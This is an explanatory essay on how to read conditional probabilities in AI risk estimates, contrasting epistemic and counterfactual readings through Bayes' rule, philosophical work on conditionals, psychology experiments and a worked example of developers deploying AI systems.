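# Counterfactual and epistemic readings of conditional probabilities in AI risk estimates

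## What can "the probability of disaster if we build it" mean?

The sentence "if we build this AI, the probability of disaster is 20%" states a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another. It has two readings. The counterfactual reading is about the consequences of building the system, and 20% is how probable a disaster would be if someone built it. On the epistemic reading, the fact that someone has built the system is evidence, and 20% is how strongly an observer should expect a disaster after learning that fact. Philosophers draw a matching distinction between two kinds of conditional sentence.

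The two answers can differ. Suppose a careful laboratory builds only designs in which its engineers have found no serious fault. An outsider who hears that the laboratory has built a design then has some reason to think it safe, because the engineers must have approved it. If the head of the company orders the same design built whatever the engineers think, the fact that it was built gives no such reason. In an industry where companies build when they feel rushed, news that a design has been built could make a disaster more credible than the design alone would.

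It is not always clear which question a published statement about AI answers. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that if developers create smarter-than-human AI this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". The word "result" suggests a claim about what creating the AI would cause. Much of the public discussion uses a looser term, "p(doom)", for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several possible meanings, including the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the probability that it does so over 80 to 200 years, and the probability that everyone dies soon after superintelligence arrives, given that it arrives. Even the last meaning could refer either to what the arrival would cause or to what we should expect on learning that it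 has happened.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of concerned forecasters put it at 0.25. Lohn suggests that imprecise terms may account for some of the disagreement over AI risk.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Textbooks write the probability of B given A as P(B|A) and normally define it as a ratio:

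P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than 0.

The probability of B given A is the share of cases where A holds in which B holds too. A fair die has three odd outcomes, one of which is a 1, so the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) warns that this is a technical usage, which may not fit the everyday idea perfectly. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, goes further and argues that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of the concept, since some genuine possibilities have probability zero, a vague probability, or none. A government that has not begun to decide whether to permit a system may have no definite probability for its own decision, and then the ratio has no denominator. The ratio works when A has a definite probability above zero.

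The ratio also gives a rule for learning, called conditioning. Someone who becomes certain of A, and of nothing stronger, should adopt the old value of P(B|A) as the new probability of B. In doing so, the person rules out the possibilities in which A is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

Often the known quantity runs in the wrong direction. A doctor may know how often sick patients test positive and want to know how often patients who test positive are sick. Bayes' rule, which follows from the ratio definition, turns the one into the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads:

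P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)].

As a simple example, suppose a potter's kiln cracks 20% of its pots, some too finely to see. When the potter taps them, 95% of sound pots ring, and so do 10% of cracked ones. Out of 1,000 pots, 800 are sound, of which 760 ring, and 200 are cracked, of which 20 ring. So 780 pots ring, and the probability that a ringing pot is cracked is 20/780, or about 2.6%. Of the 220 pots that do not ring, 180 are cracked, so the probability that a pot that does not ring is cracked is 180/220, or about 82%.

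The kiln's base rate is still 20%. This is how often it produces cracked pots, before anyone checks a particular one. Tapping sorts the pots into two groups, which together still contain 200 cracked pots in every 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* describes the same calculation in medical screening, where doctors combine how common a disease is with how reliably a test detects it.

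### Credence and chance

The word "probability" is also ambiguous. It can mean a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can also mean a chance, which is a probability that belongs to a process in the world, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, and doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* that science needs both ideas and that neither can replace the other.

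Lewis distinguished chance from credence with the example of a coin due to be tossed at noon. In the morning, a person who is certain that the chance of heads is 50% should also have a credence of 50% in heads. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin landed heads. The person's credence should now rise to nearly 100%, although the report doesn't change the fact that the chance just before noon was 50%. Lewis's general rule, the Principal Principle, is that credence should match the chance when one knows it, unless one also has evidence that bears more directly on the outcome. The witness's report is such evidence, and so is the ring of a pot.

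Chances change as events unfold. In another of Lewis's examples, a walker in a labyrinth has a 42% chance at 11:00 of reaching the centre by noon. The chance drops to 26% after some bad turns, rises to 78% after some good ones, and is 100% once the walker gets there. Likewise, a pot may have had a 20% chance of cracking when it went into the kiln, but once the kiln has cooled, the pot is either cracked or intact, and the chance is 100% or 0%. The 2.6% figure for a ringing pot can therefore only be a credence, a measure of the potter's uncertainty about a settled fact.

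The kiln's record of one cracked pot in five is strictly a frequency, not a credence or a chance. A frequency is evidence about a chance but can differ from it, since a fair coin can land heads nine times in ten tosses. Frequencies also depend on the group one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man's probability of living to 80, which differs according to whether one counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Similarly, pots on the hottest shelf may crack more often than the kiln's pots as a whole. These problems are manageable with a long record, but there is no record for a kind of AI system that nobody has yet built.

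### Three contrasts that cross

People discussing risk often confuse three distinctions with one another: between causing something and learning of it, between what is known before a check and what is known after it, and between chance and credence.

Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, uses vitamin D and sun tans to illustrate the difference between learning that a condition holds and bringing it about. A researcher who conditions on high vitamin D looks at people who already have high levels and notes how tanned they are. A researcher who intervenes instead gives people vitamin D supplements and then looks at their skin. The first group is probably more tanned, because sunshine is a hidden common cause that both raises vitamin D and darkens skin. When the vitamin D comes from a supplement, a person's level is no longer evidence of time spent in the sun.

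The kiln example can show why checking a result is a separate matter. The table gives the credence that a pot is cracked, depending on what happens to the pot and whether someone causes this or only hears about it.

| What happens | Someone brings it about | Someone learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| The pot goes through the kiln | 20% | 20% |
| The pot rings when tapped | 20% | 2.6% |

A dishonest dealer might make every pot ring by hiding a small bell in each one. The buyer would then learn nothing from the ring, and the probability that the pot is unsound would stay at the base rate of 20%. Without a hidden bell, a ring lowers that probability because the pot's soundness is usually what causes it.

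The two readings agree in the top row only because this potter fires every batch, whatever the conditions. Suppose the potter fired only in dry weather, and that damp weather made pots crack more. The 20% record would then come entirely from dry days. If we learned that a pot had been fired, the probability that it cracked would still be 20%, but if we made the potter fire on a randomly chosen day, the probability would be higher. So the two readings of "if we fire it" can differ before anyone taps a pot, and tapping can change the probability a lot even when the readings agree.

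Notation adds to the confusion because, as Schwarz points out in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, writers use P(A|B) both for the ratio defined above and for the tendency of a setup B to produce A. In one example, a light source has a 50% chance of sending a photon onto a half-silvered mirror. A photon can pass through the mirror only if it hits it, so given that a photon passed through, the probability that it hit the mirror is 1, even though the apparatus has only a 50% chance of sending a photon there. Philosophers who mixed the two usages derived a contradiction from cases like this one. Schwarz proposes writing the setup as a subscript to P and keeping the bar for ratios within that setup.

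The distinction between chance and credence is separate from the distinctions above, because a person can hold a credence about what a process would produce. Lewis gives the example of someone who is unsure whether a coin is fair: they are 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Their credence in heads is the weighted average, (0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 62%. This is a degree of belief about what the toss would produce, and the chance of heads is not 62% under any of the three hypotheses.

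Most AI forecasts have this mixed character. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the probability that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, and presents this as a belief. Irving doesn't claim the figure is precise and ties it to unresolved basic disputes. Irving writes that the deaths would come "because of" AI development, so the figure is a credence in a claim about consequences.

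Two people can state the same probability of disaster and believe different things. One forecaster may be certain that a planned system carries a 20% chance of disaster. Another may be 25% confident that the chance is 80% and 75% confident that it is zero, which also averages to 20%. Research into how the system works could move the second forecaster's estimate close to zero or close to 80%, but it would not change the first forecaster's estimate as long as they remained certain of the chance.

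*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a forum essay, argues that the probability that a bridge collapses and a p(doom) of 15% are different types of probability. For Lohn, the difference is that uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from randomness, as if we had seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A person asked for the probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, the share among the visible sides, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn proposes that experts state separately how certain they are that a catastrophe will occur and how certain they are that it will not. This would show how much ignorance lies behind a figure such as 20%, but not which reading the expert had in mind. An expert could give both answers without saying whether they concern the effects of building a system or what we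 should expect on learning that someone has built it.

### Who needs which number

A potter choosing between two kilns needs to know how often each one cracks pots, since there is no pot yet to tap. A buyer holding a pot that rings needs the 2.6%, and would be far too wary if they relied on the 20%. A shop that plans to tap every pot and sell only those that ring needs to evaluate the whole procedure. For every 1,000 pots fired, it will sell 20 cracked ones and throw away 40 sound ones. A developer choosing how to train an AI system is in the potter's position, and a company with a trained system and test results is in the buyer's. Easwaran calls the probability used to choose an act an "action probability" and the probability held after seeing evidence a "posterior". Decision theorists disagree about whether these are different in kind. Richard Jeffrey treated one's own act as a special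 piece of evidence, while causal decision theorists such as James Joyce replace the ordinary conditional probability with the probability of what would happen if one acted.

An overall forecast is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to build, because it already includes a guess about that decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher and long-standing critic of p(doom), wrote in a thread reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that "you want action-conditional doom". The post recommends at least separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. One reply objects that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional figure could drastically overstate the danger, and that people will quote it as a forecast of where the current path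 leads. The objection is fair, and it applies to any conditional figure given without specifying the system, when it would be built and by what methods.

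## What separates a conditional about the world from one about belief?

Philosophers came to separate two kinds of conditional because their standard procedure for judging an "if" sentence sometimes fails. In the footnote that introduced the procedure, Frank Ramsey imagined two people arguing about "If p, will q?" when neither knows whether p is true. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) quotes him as saying that they are "fixing their degrees of belief in q given p". The procedure therefore gives the conditional probability P(q|p) as well as a yes or no, although Lewis later proved that no single proposition has a probability that always equals P(q|p).

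Ramsey had in mind people who are unsure whether p is true. In the 1960s Robert Stalnaker extended the procedure to suppositions that a person already believes or rejects. The person adds the supposition to their beliefs, changes the others as far as consistency requires, and then considers whether the main clause is true. In the modern version, which Lindström and Rabinowicz give in *The Ramsey Test Revisited*, a person should accept "if A, B" exactly when they would accept B on learning A.

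The test works for one of the following sentences and fails for the other. The pair goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams.

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Someone who believes the Warren Commission, the official inquiry that found that Oswald killed Kennedy and acted alone, accepts the first sentence. If they learned that Oswald was innocent, they would still know that Kennedy had been shot, and would conclude that someone else had done it. But they reject the second sentence, because they think that no other assassin was waiting. The Ramsey test gives the wrong answer for the second sentence, since learning of Oswald's innocence would convince them that there was another killer. The test also gives the wrong answer for "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, no one else would have". The same person accepts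 this sentence, but if they learned that Oswald was innocent, they would stop believing that no one else killed Kennedy.

The first sentence of the pair is in the indicative mood and the second is in what is traditionally called the subjunctive. Lindström and Rabinowicz think this grammatical difference reflects a difference in meaning. Epistemic conditionals express how we would change our beliefs on receiving new information, while ontic conditionals make claims about how things would be if the facts themselves were different. The Ramsey test suits only the epistemic kind. Lindström and Rabinowicz compare the distinction to the one between credences and chances, and they allow that a speaker may use one sentence to express both kinds of conditional at once. The comparison to credences and chances is loose, since a person can also have a credence about what a process would produce, as with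 Lewis's coin of unknown bias.

### Two snack bars and a switch

Rott argues in *Moody conditionals* that the speaker's opinion of A can't fully explain the difference between the moods in the Oswald pair. The simpler explanation, which Rott finds plausible at first, is that we use the indicative when we don't know whether A is true and the subjunctive when we think it false. But a reasonable person can accept "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, Kennedy would have left Dallas unhurt" at the same time. Such a person believes that Oswald did it and admits that this belief could be wrong.

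Rott's clearest case comes from Sven Ove Hansson. A traveller approaching a town with exactly two snack bars meets a man eating a hamburger, and so has good reason to accept "If snack bar A is closed, snack bar B is open". On entering the town, the traveller sees that A is open. This doesn't justify saying "If A were closed, B would be open", because the owners may well choose their hours independently, in which case closing A would do nothing to open B. The indicative and subjunctive moods must therefore differ in more than the speaker's opinion of whether A is closed.

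Suppose each owner opens on half of all Sundays, whatever the other does, and the hamburger rules out only the possibility that both bars are closed. Three equally likely possibilities remain: both are open, only A is open, or only B is open. If the traveller learns that A is closed, the probability that B is open rises from two in three to 100%. If a health inspector instead closes A on the spot, without first checking whether it is open, the probability stays at two in three, because the hamburger links the bars only in the traveller's beliefs and closing one doesn't affect the other.

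The traveller can keep the indicative sentence even after seeing A open. As Rott points out, the traveller actually sees a lit room with people in it, and they might be cleaning or shooting a film. If A did turn out to be closed, someone must still have sold the hamburger. Rott also considers a version in which the traveller's only evidence was a light glimpsed from a distance. There, the traveller should drop the conditional after seeing A lit up, presumably because A's lights account for the glow whether or not A is serving food. The two versions differ in the traveller's evidence, not in anything about the owners, and whether the traveller should keep the epistemic conditional depends on that evidence.

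Rott takes another example from Tor Sandqvist. A big switch has three positions: left, centre and right. Someone tells you that it is not on the right, so you accept "If it is not in the centre, it is on the left". You then see the leftmost part of the switch and learn that it is not on the left. You now believe it is in the centre. But you trust your eyes more than your informant, so if you had to give up that belief, you would also stop believing your informant. You therefore accept "If it is not in the centre, it is on the right", which contradicts what you were told.

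The indicative "If the switch is not in the centre, it is on the right" describes the strength of your evidence. The matching subjunctive, "If it were not in the centre, it would be on the right", is unacceptable because moving the switch out of the centre would not send it to the right. The example also counts against the simple explanation of mood, because you use the indicative while believing that the switch is in the centre.

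Rott concludes that indicative conditionals are usually epistemic and subjunctive ones usually ontic, but he allows exceptions. "If it really were the case that Oswald did not kill Kennedy, we would all have been fooled for decades" is subjunctive but concerns what we should conclude. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, gives a similar case, adapted from Paul Grice. The organiser of a treasure hunt says that the treasure is in the attic or the garden. One player sends a partner to the garden, searches the attic, and finds the treasure there. Asked to explain the instruction, the player says, "If it hadn't been in the attic it would have been in the garden." The sentence sounds fine, though it rests entirely on the organiser's hint. An indicative can equally have a causal basis, as in "If she touched that, she got a shock".

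### What each reading keeps fixed

Rott proposes that the readings differ in how they treat time. To judge either kind of conditional, we go back to the time of the antecedent, A, and change earlier events as little as possible so that A happens smoothly. For an ontic conditional, we then let events run forward from A according to the laws of nature or the most plausible sequence, and the result may look nothing like the actual present. For an epistemic conditional, we must also keep later events for which we have comparatively good evidence, so that the story ends in a present that fits everything we think we know.

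On the ontic reading of the Oswald pair, we go back to Dallas in 1963, suppose that Oswald does not shoot, and consider how the day would have continued. Kennedy's death came after that point, so we need not assume it. On the epistemic reading, we still assume that Kennedy was killed, because the evidence for his death is much better than the evidence about who fired, and so we conclude that someone else killed him.

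Edgington explains the pair without assuming that "if" has two meanings. Both sentences express confidence in B supposing A, but from different standpoints. The indicative gives our present confidence that someone else killed Kennedy, supposing Oswald did not. The subjunctive gives our view of how likely it was, in 1963, that someone else would kill Kennedy if Oswald did not. Her account and Rott's have much the same consequence for readers of risk estimates, who need to know which facts an estimate takes as given.

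Another of Edgington's examples complicates the rule that everything after A is free to change. A driver whose car has broken down on the way to the airport tells a mechanic, "If I had caught that plane I'd be halfway to Paris by now." The mechanic, who has been listening to the radio, replies that the plane has crashed, so the driver would be dead. If the crash was a rare chance event that one more passenger would not have affected, the mechanic seems to be right, even though the crash happened after the driver would have boarded and nobody could have predicted it. Edgington concludes that when we judge what would have happened, we should keep later facts that bear on the outcome and that A would not have affected. The rule for the ontic reading is then that whatever A could have changed is free to change.

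### Conditionals about the future

Forecasts of AI risk concern future events, where neither grammar nor time is much help in telling the two readings apart. Rott finds it hard to identify a substantial difference between them for such events. We have no direct knowledge of the future, so we judge "if A happens, B will happen" by the laws of nature, and we use the same laws to work out what would have happened in the past. Rott's account of time also suggests little difference, because the epistemic reading is distinguished by keeping our evidence about events after A, and we have little or no such evidence if A lies in the future.

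The philosopher V. H. Dudman reached a related conclusion from grammar. Lindström and Rabinowicz report his example, "If Oswald does not kill Kennedy, then no one else will". Someone who said this before the assassination would have been making the same claim we make today with "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, no one else would have". Dudman holds that we arrive at both sentences by imagining events unfolding from the point where the condition is met, but that we arrive at "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did" by argument: someone shot Kennedy, Oswald did not, therefore someone else did. Everyday warnings seem to support grouping the first two sentences together. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, a speaker warns, "If you go in you will get hurt." The listener stays outside, the roof collapses, and the speaker says, "if you had gone in you would have got hurt.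 I told you so."

In the roof example the readings agree because learning that the listener had gone in would give no reason to think the roof sounder or weaker than before. Forecasting from laws of nature also requires facts about the present, which an observer may not know. If A would be evidence of one of those unknown facts, then learning that A has happened and bringing A about can lead to opposite forecasts.

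Morton (2004), in *Indicative versus subjunctive in future conditionals*, describes such a case. Observers see a bomb in the distance and have good evidence that it will explode if anyone touches it, though bombs are occasionally duds. Live bombs are marked with orange paint, which the observers can't see in the fading light. Their agent, Lara, is close enough to see the colour and would never touch a live bomb. The observers can say, "If Lara touches it, it will explode", and conclude that she will leave it alone. They can also say, "If Lara touches it, it will not explode", because her touching it would be a sign that it is a dud. Both sentences are reasonable, even though they share the same "if" clause.

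Suppose Lara is imperfect. She touches half of the duds she comes across and, by mistake, 1% of the live bombs. If 5% of bombs are duds, then out of 2,000 bombs, 1,900 are live and she touches 19 of them. The other 100 are duds and she touches 50. Of the 69 bombs she touches, 19 explode, or about 28%. Yet if someone pushed her hand onto a bomb chosen at random, the probability of an explosion would be 95%. The careful laboratory described earlier is in Lara's position, since its engineers can see facts that outsiders cannot.

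Rott's account of time can accommodate this case if we ask what has to change before A. We can suppose that Lara touches the bomb by imagining that she slips, which leaves the bomb as it probably is, or by imagining that the bomb has no orange paint, which makes her touch unsurprising. An observer who learns that she touched it should weigh both explanations and, given how careful Lara is, favour the second. But an observer asking what her touch would cause has to hold the bomb's state fixed.

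A can also reveal something a person has already done. In one of Edgington's examples, a traveller knows that the boss has told one of two assistants to come to the station, but not which one, and so believes that if Bob doesn't come, Ann will. Bob's absence would show that the boss had asked Ann, but it would not cause her to come. In another example, which Edgington takes from Jonathan Bennett, the roads are well built and rain does not make them slippery. A leaflet, apparently from the council, predicts rain tomorrow and warns that workers will oil the roads, which will make them slippery. The reader suspects a hoax, and the sky looks clear. Rain would be a sign that the leaflet is genuine and that the roads will therefore be oily. It is then reasonable to believe "If it rains tomorrow, the roads will be slippery", even though the rain would not cause this.

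Philosophers still disagree about where "will" sentences belong. Dudman groups them with the "would" sentences, as Bennett once did before changing his mind. Edgington keeps them with the other indicatives and regards a causal connection as just the most common reason for believing one. Morton thinks the same words can express two different thoughts, and that it is better to classify the thoughts than the sentences. Günther (2022), in *Causal and Evidential Conditionals*, includes a causal model in a person's set of beliefs, because judging a conditional seems to depend on beliefs about both particular facts and causes. A forecaster does not need to settle the classification, only to recognize that a plain "if ... will" sentence can rest on either basis, as anyone who accepts the bomb and station examples must admit.

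Wording can help separate the two readings. According to Edgington, only explicitly causal words such as "produce", "make", "result" or "outcome" force a causal reading. This supports the causal reading of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning, whereas a bare "20% if we build it" could be causal or epistemic. Writing "if we were to build it" may also help, but how much is disputed. The philosopher Keith DeRose holds that "were to" sentences mean the same as plain future ones, except that they must not depend on backtracking, which is reasoning from the antecedent back to what must have led to it. *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation* contests this with a backtracking example from Lewis.

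Another clue, which Morton adapts from Bennett, is whether the sentence would still interest someone who was certain that A would not happen. If the observers know that Lara will stay away from the bomb, "it will explode" is still worth knowing because it warns everyone else not to touch it, but "it will not explode", said because she is careful, is now pointless. Ramsey made the same point in the longer passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, where he wrote that if p turns out to be false, "these degrees of belief are rendered void". By the same reasoning, a figure for what an AI system would do if someone built it remains useful after everyone has agreed not to build it, while a figure for what to conclude on hearing that someone has built it does not. Morton considers such clues fallible.

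### How people judge an "if" sentence

Since the words don't settle the reading, it matters how people answer such questions. Psychologists often show participants a set of cases and ask for the probability of an "if" sentence about them. *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, a study with Chinese and Japanese participants, used seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. The sentence was "If the chip is square, then it is black", about a chip picked at random. Someone who follows the Ramsey test considers only the squares and answers 3/4. Someone who gives the probability that the chip is both square and black answers 3/7. In elementary logic, "if A, B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so only the white square makes the sentence false and the answer is 6/7.

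Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, ran three experiments to compare three ways people might judge the probability of "if A, then B". Participants saw the frequencies of all four combinations of A and B being true or false. The results let them reject the answer from elementary logic. Half of the participants used the conditional probability of B given A, and most of the rest used the probability that A and B are both true. The second method could badly distort a risk estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a system will be built, and a 50% chance of disaster if it is, would answer 5% instead of 50%.

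Questions about chips don't involve causal reasoning, but *The probability of causal conditionals* (Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments on sentences about causes and on related counterfactuals. Participants rated the probability of each of the four combinations of A and B, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate the probability of A, of B given A, and of B given not-A. The probability of B given A was by far the best predictor of how probable participants judged the conditional to be. This supports the Ramsey test, but it doesn't show which reading people had in mind, because the readings can easily agree when A is a cause of B.

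In *Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries*, Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann used an animated machine to separate the two kinds of conditional. A purple bowling ball drops onto a mouse wheel and sets off two chains of events, one ending in the fall of a yellow basketball and the other in the fall of a red one. In their fifth experiment, 542 people recruited online saw the mechanism once and then watched 15 runs with it covered. The machine was unreliable, so a ball sometimes fell without the others. Each person rated an "if" sentence from 0 to 100%. They also imagined that someone had stopped the first ball from falling, for instance by gluing it in place, and rated whether the other ball would have stayed put.

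| "If" sentence | How the first event relates to the second | How much lower people rated the "if ... had not" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| If the purple ball falls, the yellow ball falls | Cause | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| If the yellow ball falls, the red ball falls | Effect of the same cause | 11 points |
| If the yellow ball falls, the purple ball fell | Effect | 32 points |

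People gave the two sentences similar ratings when the first event caused the second, and different ratings when it was only a sign of the second. The second sentence was about balls that do not fall, which alone could change the ratings, but the frequencies suggest that this doesn't explain the largest gap. In one version of the runs, the purple ball had fallen in 50% of the cases where the yellow one fell, and had stayed put in about 83% of the cases where the yellow one stayed put. Based on frequencies alone, people should have rated the "if ... had not" sentence about 33 points higher, but they rated it 22 points lower.

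The sixth experiment, with 166 people, replicated only part of this. Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues put every "if" sentence in the past tense and asked about one further, unseen run. The gap was 16 points when people reasoned back from the yellow ball to the purple one, and 22 points when they reasoned back from red to yellow. There was no reliable gap when they reasoned forward from yellow to red, which the researchers attribute to the change in procedure. These gaps are also weaker evidence than those in the fifth experiment, since the frequencies alone would produce a gap of about 13 points. Another result is harder to reconcile with the Ramsey test. The conditional probability was 80% for every "if" sentence, yet people gave higher ratings to the one that ran from cause to effect. The researchers suggest that people may have used their knowledge of the mechanism to judge how stable the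 pattern was, or may accept "if" sentences less readily when A is only a sign of B.

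## How is each probability calculated, and when do the two agree?

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Alignment, the task of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend, may be easy or hard for this kind of system, and an outside observer gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. The developer's engineers have a better idea which it is. The developer deploys with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Deployment ends in catastrophe with probability 0.02 if alignment is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. If the developer doesn't deploy, there is no catastrophe.

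In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers in this position, alignment is easy for 500 and hard for the other 500. In the easy group, 450 deploy and 9 of those cause a catastrophe. In the hard group, 150 deploy and 60 of those cause a catastrophe. So 69 of the 600 developers who deploy, or 11.5%, cause a catastrophe. An observer who hears that a developer has deployed should put the risk at 11.5% and become 75% confident that alignment is easy, since it is easy for 450 of the 600.

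Now suppose a government orders all 1,000 to deploy, whatever their engineers think. The order provides no evidence about alignment, so the observer remains 50% confident that it is easy. There will be 10 catastrophes among the 500 easy cases and 200 among the 500 hard ones, so the risk is 21%. The sentence "if the developer deploys, there will be a catastrophe" therefore has a probability of 11.5% on the epistemic reading and 21% on the counterfactual reading.

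### Revised and unrevised weights

Both figures are weighted averages of the same two risks, 2% and 40%:

- Epistemic: (0.75 × 0.02) + (0.25 × 0.40) = 0.115
- Counterfactual: (0.50 × 0.02) + (0.50 × 0.40) = 0.21

Only the weights differ. For the epistemic number, the observer first uses the news of deployment to revise the credences in "easy" and "hard". For the counterfactual number, the observer leaves them alone. If K stands for each hypothesis in turn, the general formulas are:

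- Epistemic: P(B|A) = the sum of P(K|A) × P(B|A and K)
- Counterfactual: P(B|do(A)) = the sum of P(K) × P(B|A and K)

Philosophers call the K's dependency hypotheses because each describes how B depends on A. According to *Subjunctive conditional probability* (Schwarz, 2018), the hypotheses must be detailed enough that someone who knows which one is true would give B the same probability under both ways of supposing A.

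The counterfactual formula gives a wrong answer if the hypotheses are poorly chosen. Treating easy and hard cases as a single hypothesis yields 11.5%. Sorting the cases by whether a catastrophe occurs yields 6.9%, because 69 of the original 1,000 developers cause one. That answer implies that forcing the 400 cautious developers to deploy would add no risk. The hypotheses should cover the facts that affect the outcome and that deployment cannot change.

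The philosopher Brian Skyrms put the counterfactual rule in terms of chance. *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* (Bradley, 2016) states Skyrms's Thesis as the claim that our credence in "if A were the case, B would be" should equal our expected conditional chance of B given A. The calculation is the same as for Lewis's coin of unknown bias. For the developer, the possible chances of catastrophe are 2% and 40%, which again average 21%.

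Bradley also explains why the 2% and the 40% appear in both averages. Suppose a person's chance of lung cancer, given that they smoke, is 60%. Taking up smoking makes cancer more likely but does not alter the 60%, which describes how cancer depends on smoking whether or not the person smokes. Similarly, news of a deployment can change our view of which chance applies without changing the chance of catastrophe when alignment is hard.

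### Imaging

Lewis introduced another way to calculate the counterfactual probability in 1976, called imaging. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. To image on A, we move the probability of each world in which A is false to the nearest world in which A is true. Worlds in which A is already true keep the probability they had.

In this simple form, the rule assumes there is always a single nearest world. Schwarz doubts this, because even someone who knew every physical fact could not say how a coin left in a pocket would have landed if tossed. Peter Gärdenfors's generalization of the rule avoids this assumption by letting us divide a world's probability among several near ones. We need this version for the developer example. If a developer holds back when alignment is hard, some of the nearest worlds with deployment end in catastrophe and others do not, and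 we divide the probability between them 40 to 60.

The table shows six kinds of world, with the number of cases in every 1,000.

| Alignment | Developer | Catastrophe? | At the start | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Deploys | Yes | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Easy | Deploys | No | 441 | 735 | 490 |
| Easy | Holds back | No | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | Deploys | Yes | 60 | 100 | 200 |
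| Hard | Deploys | No | 90 | 150 | 300 |
| Hard | Holds back | No | 350 | 0 | 0 |

To condition on deployment, we delete the 400 cases in which the developer holds back and scale up the other 600 to total 1,000, which gives 115 catastrophes. To image on deployment, we move the 50 easy cases of holding back to the easy cases of deployment and the 350 hard ones to the hard cases, which gives 210 catastrophes.

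Lewis regarded each procedure as the smallest possible change, in a different sense. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes conditioning as minimal globally and imaging as minimal locally. Conditioning preserves the proportions among the worlds with deployment. For example, safe easy cases rise from 441 to 735 and hard catastrophes from 60 to 100, so the ratio between them stays the same. Imaging changes that ratio, but it moves no probability from hard cases to easy ones. Conditioning cuts the hard cases from 500 to 250, which is reasonable as an inference about the developer's situation but would be absurd as an effect of deploying.

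The counterfactual answer depends on which worlds we count as near ours. Schwarz's *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* uses the example of a government that bailed out its banks. If it actually didn't, and only made everyone believe that it had, the banks probably survived. But if it hadn't bailed them out, some would probably have gone bankrupt. A world with a faked bailout may resemble ours more closely overall than one with bankruptcies, since later events could be much the same. So to get the counterfactual answer, we have to use worlds that match ours up to the decision and then develop by the usual laws.

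Schwarz calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty" for this reason. We could even divide the probability of every excluded world among all the worlds with deployment, in proportion to their original probabilities. The 400 cases of holding back would then add 6 to the 9 easy catastrophes and 40 to the 60 hard ones, giving the same 115 that we got by conditioning. So imaging gives the counterfactual number only when we add a view about which facts to hold fixed.

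### Pearl's do(A)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplies that view with a causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes. To model an intervention, we replace the equation that determines A with one that sets A to the chosen value. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls this a "mini-surgery" because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the developer example, we replace the equation that makes the decision to deploy depend on the difficulty of alignment, but keep the one that makes the risk depend on that difficulty.

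The new probabilities follow from the old ones by division. If z is everything relevant that was settled before the decision, then:

P(A, B and z|do(A)) = P(A, B and z) / P(A|z)

Pearl's division turns the 9 catastrophes where alignment is easy into 9/0.9 = 10, and the 60 where it is hard into 60/0.3 = 200, as with imaging. Conditioning instead divides every case by 0.6, the overall probability of deployment. Pearl's division gives more weight to developers who deploy when deployment is unlikely. The 150 who deploy although alignment is hard represent all 500 who face hard alignment, so each counts as more than three developers.

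An analyst could make this calculation without forcing anyone to deploy if the records showed how hard alignment was in each case, or at least whatever the developers knew about it. An analyst who has only a list of deployments and their outcomes can calculate only the 11.5% figure.

Pearl proves that do(A) is a form of imaging under two conditions. Worlds with the same history up to the action must count as equally near, and we must divide probability among equally near worlds in proportion to the probability they already had. Schwarz shows that the other rules are forms of imaging too. In Skyrms's version we divide each world's probability according to the chances in that world, and in the version with dependency hypotheses we divide it according to P(B|A and K). In the developer example all four rules give 21%.

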